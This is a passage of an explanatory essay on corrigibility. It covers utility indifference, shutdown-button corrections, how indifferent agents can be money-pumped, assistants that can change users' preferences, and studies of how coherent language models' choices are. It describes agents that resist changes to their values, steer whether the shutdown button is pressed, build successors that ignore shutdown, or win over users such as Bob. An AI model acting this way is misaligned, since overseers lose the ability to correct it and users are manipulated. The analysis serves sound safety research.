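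Armstrong showed that an agent that judges by its present values can resist changes to those values even when it is unsure of them. One example is a delivery drone that judged it a waste to check where the customer was.

The proofs by Everitt and colleagues assume conditions that can fail. The reward function must not affect the world directly, as it would if people could read it and cooperated more with a robot whose function they liked. It must also score only the state of the world, not the reward function itself. For the agent that foresees the change, the function must also carry no information about what will happen next. Everitt and colleagues suggest that common training methods may already differ in how they treat a change to the reward function. Q-learning, which scores an action as if the best actions will follow, may ignore the change, while some versions of SARSA, which scores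 an action by what the agent actually goes on to do, may take it into account.

A robot that ignores the coming change to its objective is easy to correct but also easy to exploit. Suppose nothing can stop Monday night's update, and a seller offers a cart that would raise Tuesday's haul of rocks from 10 to 14, in exchange for 3 units of charge. The robot that ignores the change accepts, then spends Tuesday collecting diamonds without the cart. By both its old and new objectives, it is 3 units worse off than if it had refused, which is a sure loss. A robot that foresees the change refuses the cart, but it would also have spent 9 units to keep a mistaken objective. A designer who expects to make corrections may therefore reasonably prefer the robot that ignores the change, even though it wastes charge.

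### Compensating the agent

Another approach lets the agent foresee the change but makes it indifferent to whether the change happens. In *Proper value learning through indifference*, Armstrong argues that Gandhi's price for becoming a mass murderer should be the difference, by his current values, between the effects that the present Gandhi and the murderous one would have. At that price, Gandhi neither gains nor loses. *Utility indifference* builds the same compensation into an agent's objective. The LessWrong page *utility indifference* describes Armstrong's original report as the first, though unsuccessful, proposal for stopping an agent from resisting shutdown.

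Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, study a version with a shutdown button. The agent acts, somebody does or does not press the button, and the agent acts again. It has a normal utility function N and a function S that rewards shutting down. If the designers pick a fixed reward for shutting down, a figure that is too low gives the agent a reason to stop people pressing the button. If the figure is too high, the agent has a reason to get them to press it, perhaps by behaving badly. The remedy is to use N when nobody presses the button, and otherwise S plus a correction that depends on the first act, *a*:

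*f*(*a*) = E(N | no press, *a*) − E(S | press, *a*)

Here E is the agent's expectation. The first term adds what the agent would have expected if nobody had pressed the button, and the second subtracts what it expects from shutting down. The act is then worth E(N | no press, *a*) whether or not somebody presses the button, so the agent will not give up any of this value to change the chance of a press.

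In *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017) apply the same method to replacing one reward function with another. The robot could have scored 10 by the rock function and will score 12 by the diamond function, so after the update it receives a correction of 10 − 12 = −2. Its total is 10 whether or not the update happens, and using charge to block or hasten the update only lowers that total. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent corrected this way acts optimally by its old function before the change and by its new one afterwards.

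Their own example is a robot that hands out wristbands to adults at a concert and later serves drinks to people wearing them. Half the customers are adults, and looks indicate age correctly two times in three. A person checks one customer in a hundred and penalises the robot for mistakes. Without a correction, the robot earns about 0.50 per customer if it gives wristbands only to people who look old enough, and 0.99 if it gives them to everyone, because it can sell more drinks. With the correction, the robot gains nothing from later sales when it hands out wristbands, so it gives them only to people who look old enough. However, the correction is unstable because the robot expects the same total with or without it, and so has no reason to stop anyone deleting it.

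### Bets against an indifferent agent

The robot's compensation is only a number in its objective, whereas Gandhi could have spent his payment on good works. The robot can therefore accept trades that score well on its objective but leave it with less of everything.

If the update is certain, the indifferent robot buys the cart for 3 units. With the cart, it could have scored 14 − 3 = 11 by the rock function, so the correction brings its total to 11, compared with 10 if it refuses. It never uses the cart, so by both functions it has lost 3 units for nothing. The change-ignoring robot did the same, for a related reason. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports Armstrong's result that making an agent indifferent to an event is equivalent, in a certain sense, to making it act as if the event will not happen.

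Suppose instead that the update has a 50 per cent chance of coming and the robot can't affect it. A bookie offers a bet that pays the robot 1 unit if the update doesn't come and costs it 50 if it does. The robot considers only what happens if the update doesn't come, so it accepts, although it loses 24.5 units on average. Armstrong and O'Rourke describe a similar agent that would bet against an event at any odds. The bookie can't make the loss certain, though. He would need the robot to take a second bet, like the farmer's third ticket, that costs it something if the update doesn't come and pays if it does. The robot would refuse this bet at any price, because it gives no weight to the winnings.

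The loss can become certain if the agent can influence when its shutdown button is pressed. In an example from Soares and colleagues, the agent's normal function assigns a coin toss a value of 10 if it lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the toss is worth 5 on average. The agent could also build a small arm that presses the button if the coin lands tails. If the button is not pressed, the coin must have landed heads, so the agent values building the arm at 10. Soares and colleagues compare this to managing the news, and suggest that reasoning about what an act would cause might prevent it.

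They let the agent build the arm for free. If a seller charged 4 units for it, the agent would still buy, since 10 − 4 is more than 5. But the arm doesn't affect the coin, so by the normal function the agent gets 6 instead of 10 if the coin lands heads, and −4 instead of 0 if it lands tails. The agent loses 4 units either way in a single trade, and it would buy the arm at any price below 5.

The correction has another drawback. Suppose the agent writes software for heavy machinery and could make the machines stop when somebody presses the button. Soares and colleagues prove that it will not accept even the slightest inconvenience to do this, however low a value S assigns to machines that keep running, because the correction cancels the penalty. *Human Control* (2023) similarly concludes that indifferent agents obey shutdown instructions only in a weak sense and may build other agents that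 don't obey. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) considers a version of the correction that gives the agent only the value it expects once it has reached the point where someone can press the button. The agent will then avoid that point for any small benefit, such as reusing the button's parts.

### When the user changes

An assistant with a fixed design raises the same questions if the person it serves changes. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll and colleagues imagine that Alice asks her assistant to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, but later asks for some. If cancelling or restarting a meal subscription costs £10 each time, an assistant that obeys her latest request will pay whenever she changes her mind. One that obeys her first request will pay only once, but may be acting on preferences she no longer has.

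To study such cases, they extend the standard model of an agent acting in steps, the Markov decision process. A *dynamic-reward* Markov decision process has five parts:

- the possible states of the world, *s*
- the person's possible cognitive states, θ, which include anything that affects how they evaluate things
- the assistant's possible actions, *a*
- a rule T(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*) giving the probability of each next state of the world and of the person
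- a reward function R_θ for each cognitive state

The assistant's action can therefore change both the world and the standard the person judges it by. If no policy is best under every reward function the person might come to have, the problem is *normatively ambiguous*, and someone has to choose which of those functions to evaluate policies by.

In their main example, an assistant can show Bob conspiracy theories or do nothing, which is worth 0. At first Bob rates being shown them at −100. Seeing them turns him into a believer, who rates being shown more at +100. Three rounds of conspiracy theories total −300 by his original preferences and +300 by his later ones. If each round is judged by the preferences Bob has at the time, the total is −100 + 100 + 100 = +100, so an assistant that maximizes this total will convert him. Over two rounds the total would be 0, and the assistant would be indifferent.

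Carroll and colleagues compare eight objectives. The table shows what each implies for Bob over three rounds and how it treats changes that might benefit someone.

| Preferences that count | What the assistant does to Bob | Effect on change more generally |
|---|---|---|
| Those he has at each moment | Converts him | Rewards making people easier to please |
| Those he has at the end | Converts him | Ignores any earlier objection |
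| Those he has at the start | Leaves him alone | Can lock in early preferences |
| Those he would have had without the assistant | Leaves him alone | Gives up on improving his natural course |
| Those he has at each moment, with their natural course left unchanged | Leaves him alone | Forbids influence, including the useful kind |
| Those he has now, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Can still reward quick tricks such as clickbait |
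| One set that the designer picks as correct | Depends on the set | Requires the designer to judge which values are right |
| All he might have, none of which may rate the assistant worse than inaction | Leaves him alone | Often permits only inaction |

Using a person's initial preferences is less safe than it looks. It would lead a therapy chatbot to encourage whatever unhealthy thinking a patient arrived with, and it can also change the person's preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt Parfit's case of Derek, who longs to be a poet but would hate the life once he had it. An assistant serving his initial preferences should push him into poetry and keep him there, even though he will rate every day of it at −10.

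They argue that developers already make some of these choices implicitly when they use existing methods. Recommender systems that maximise clicks over time have an objective like the one in the first row. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a language model on people's comparisons of its answers, has an objective like the one in the second, because people judge an answer after it has affected them. This could help explain why such models flatter their users.

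The last objective in the table is a much stricter version of the test for sure loss. An assistant avoids a sure loss if its policy is no worse than the alternative according to at least one of the person's possible sets of values. It meets the last objective only if its policy is no worse than inaction according to all of them. Converting Bob easily passes the test for sure loss, since he would be delighted once he believed, but it fails the last objective. Ruling out sure losses therefore does very little to protect people from an assistant that can change what they want.

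### Whether capable systems would avoid exploitation

Some writers expect advanced AI to have no exploitable preferences. They argue that exploitable preferences make a system less competent, and that developers, competition and eventually AI systems themselves will push AI strongly towards competence. A system with no exploitable preferences would satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, so people could predict its behaviour by treating it as an expected utility maximiser.

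Each step has problems. Money pumps support most of the axioms but not *continuity*, which is roughly the condition that a person will accept a small enough risk of something terrible to get something better. An agent that violates it may pay a penny to avoid any risk of disaster, however tiny, but this is not a sure loss. The conclusion also rules out almost no behavior unless something limits what the system can want. An agent that pays to swap an apple for a banana, then a carrot, then an apple again might value having each one at that particular time.

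The argument about agents with changing values depends most on the claim that competence removes exploitability, and that claim is doubtful. Company boards face strong competition, yet they vote by majority, which can produce circular preferences even if each director's own preferences are orderly. Being exploitable does no harm until someone is in a position to take advantage of it, and that person could often use fraud or better information instead, which no axiom protects against. Checking every preference against every other also takes computation that the system could use for something else. Even a system that can redesign its successor may have no reason to fix the problem. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a successor with orderly preferences might pay to get A instead of C, which the original system would regard as paying for something worse.

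Despite these objections, pressure for competence should still make systems less exploitable than they would otherwise be, especially in situations they often meet. But a system whose objective will change can be exploited even if it satisfies all the axioms, because they govern preferences only at one time. The robot that bought the cart satisfied them all on Monday and again on Tuesday. Its designers also had a reason to leave it exploitable, because they wanted to be able to correct it.

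### What language models choose

Researchers have begun to measure how orderly language models' choices are. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, asked seven models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. They fitted one ranking to each model's choices in each of four subject areas. The rankings predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices overall and at least 88.9 per cent in each area. A model whose choices fit a ranking this closely gives little opportunity to a seller who relies on circular preferences.

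*Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) uses a stricter standard. If a model picks A over B 70 per cent of the time and B over C 70 per cent of the time, it should pick A over C at least 70 per cent of the time. Every model tested broke this rule significantly often, and random noise around a single ranking could not explain the pattern. The two results are compatible, because a single ranking can predict most choices and still miss a pattern in the rest. Breaking the rule does not make a model pumpable. If the model in this example picks A over C only 60 per cent of the time, it breaks the rule but still usually prefers A. It would also pass the looser test in *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), which at its most lenient requires only that a model follow one order at least half the time.

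A seller may be able to exploit a model more easily through the way options are presented. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) finds that models respond coherently to the economic content of options, but that irrelevant features of the menu also shift their choices. A seller who controls the menu might get a model to swap one option for another under one layout and swap back under a different layout, charging a fee each time.

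Sure losses appear in models' forecasts. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (2026) asked the model GPT-OSS-120B 14 related questions about a stock on each of 100 occasions, and calculated how much a bookie could win for certain by betting against the answers. This guaranteed profit averaged about £2.07 per £1,000 staked. It was at least 0.1 per cent of the stake on 48 occasions and at least 1 per cent on six, far more than rounding could produce. These losses come from inconsistent beliefs held at one time, like those of the bettor who misjudged Andi's height, and involve no change in values.

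All of this concerns what models say they would choose, and Zhou and Ackerman found that such choices can be a poor guide to what models do. They asked the same seven models to write essays, grant abstracts and incident reports and to translate from Chinese, and told them that a sponsor would fund a certain outcome if their work won a competition. Judges who didn't know which outcome was at stake preferred the work done for a highly ranked outcome 51.2 per cent of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance. The models were able to do better work, since judges preferred what they wrote when urged to try hard 76.8 per cent of the time. A money pump works through choices alone, so a model might still accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off, even over outcomes it would not work for. But its stated ranking gives little reason to expect that it would give something up to protect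 its objective.

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) come closer to testing how models regard changes to themselves. They gave eight models hypothetical trade-offs involving shutdown, deletion, oversight, capability restrictions, reduced computing power and leisure time. An agent like the foreseeing robot should give up more as the threat to its goals grows. They detected no trade-off in 26 of the 48 combinations of model and topic, and found meaningfully coherent preferences in only five. This is weak evidence about attitudes to value change, since a model can lose computing power and keep its values, and the models date from 2025. A more direct test would give a model a budget, tell it how developers are about to retrain it, and record what it buys before and after.
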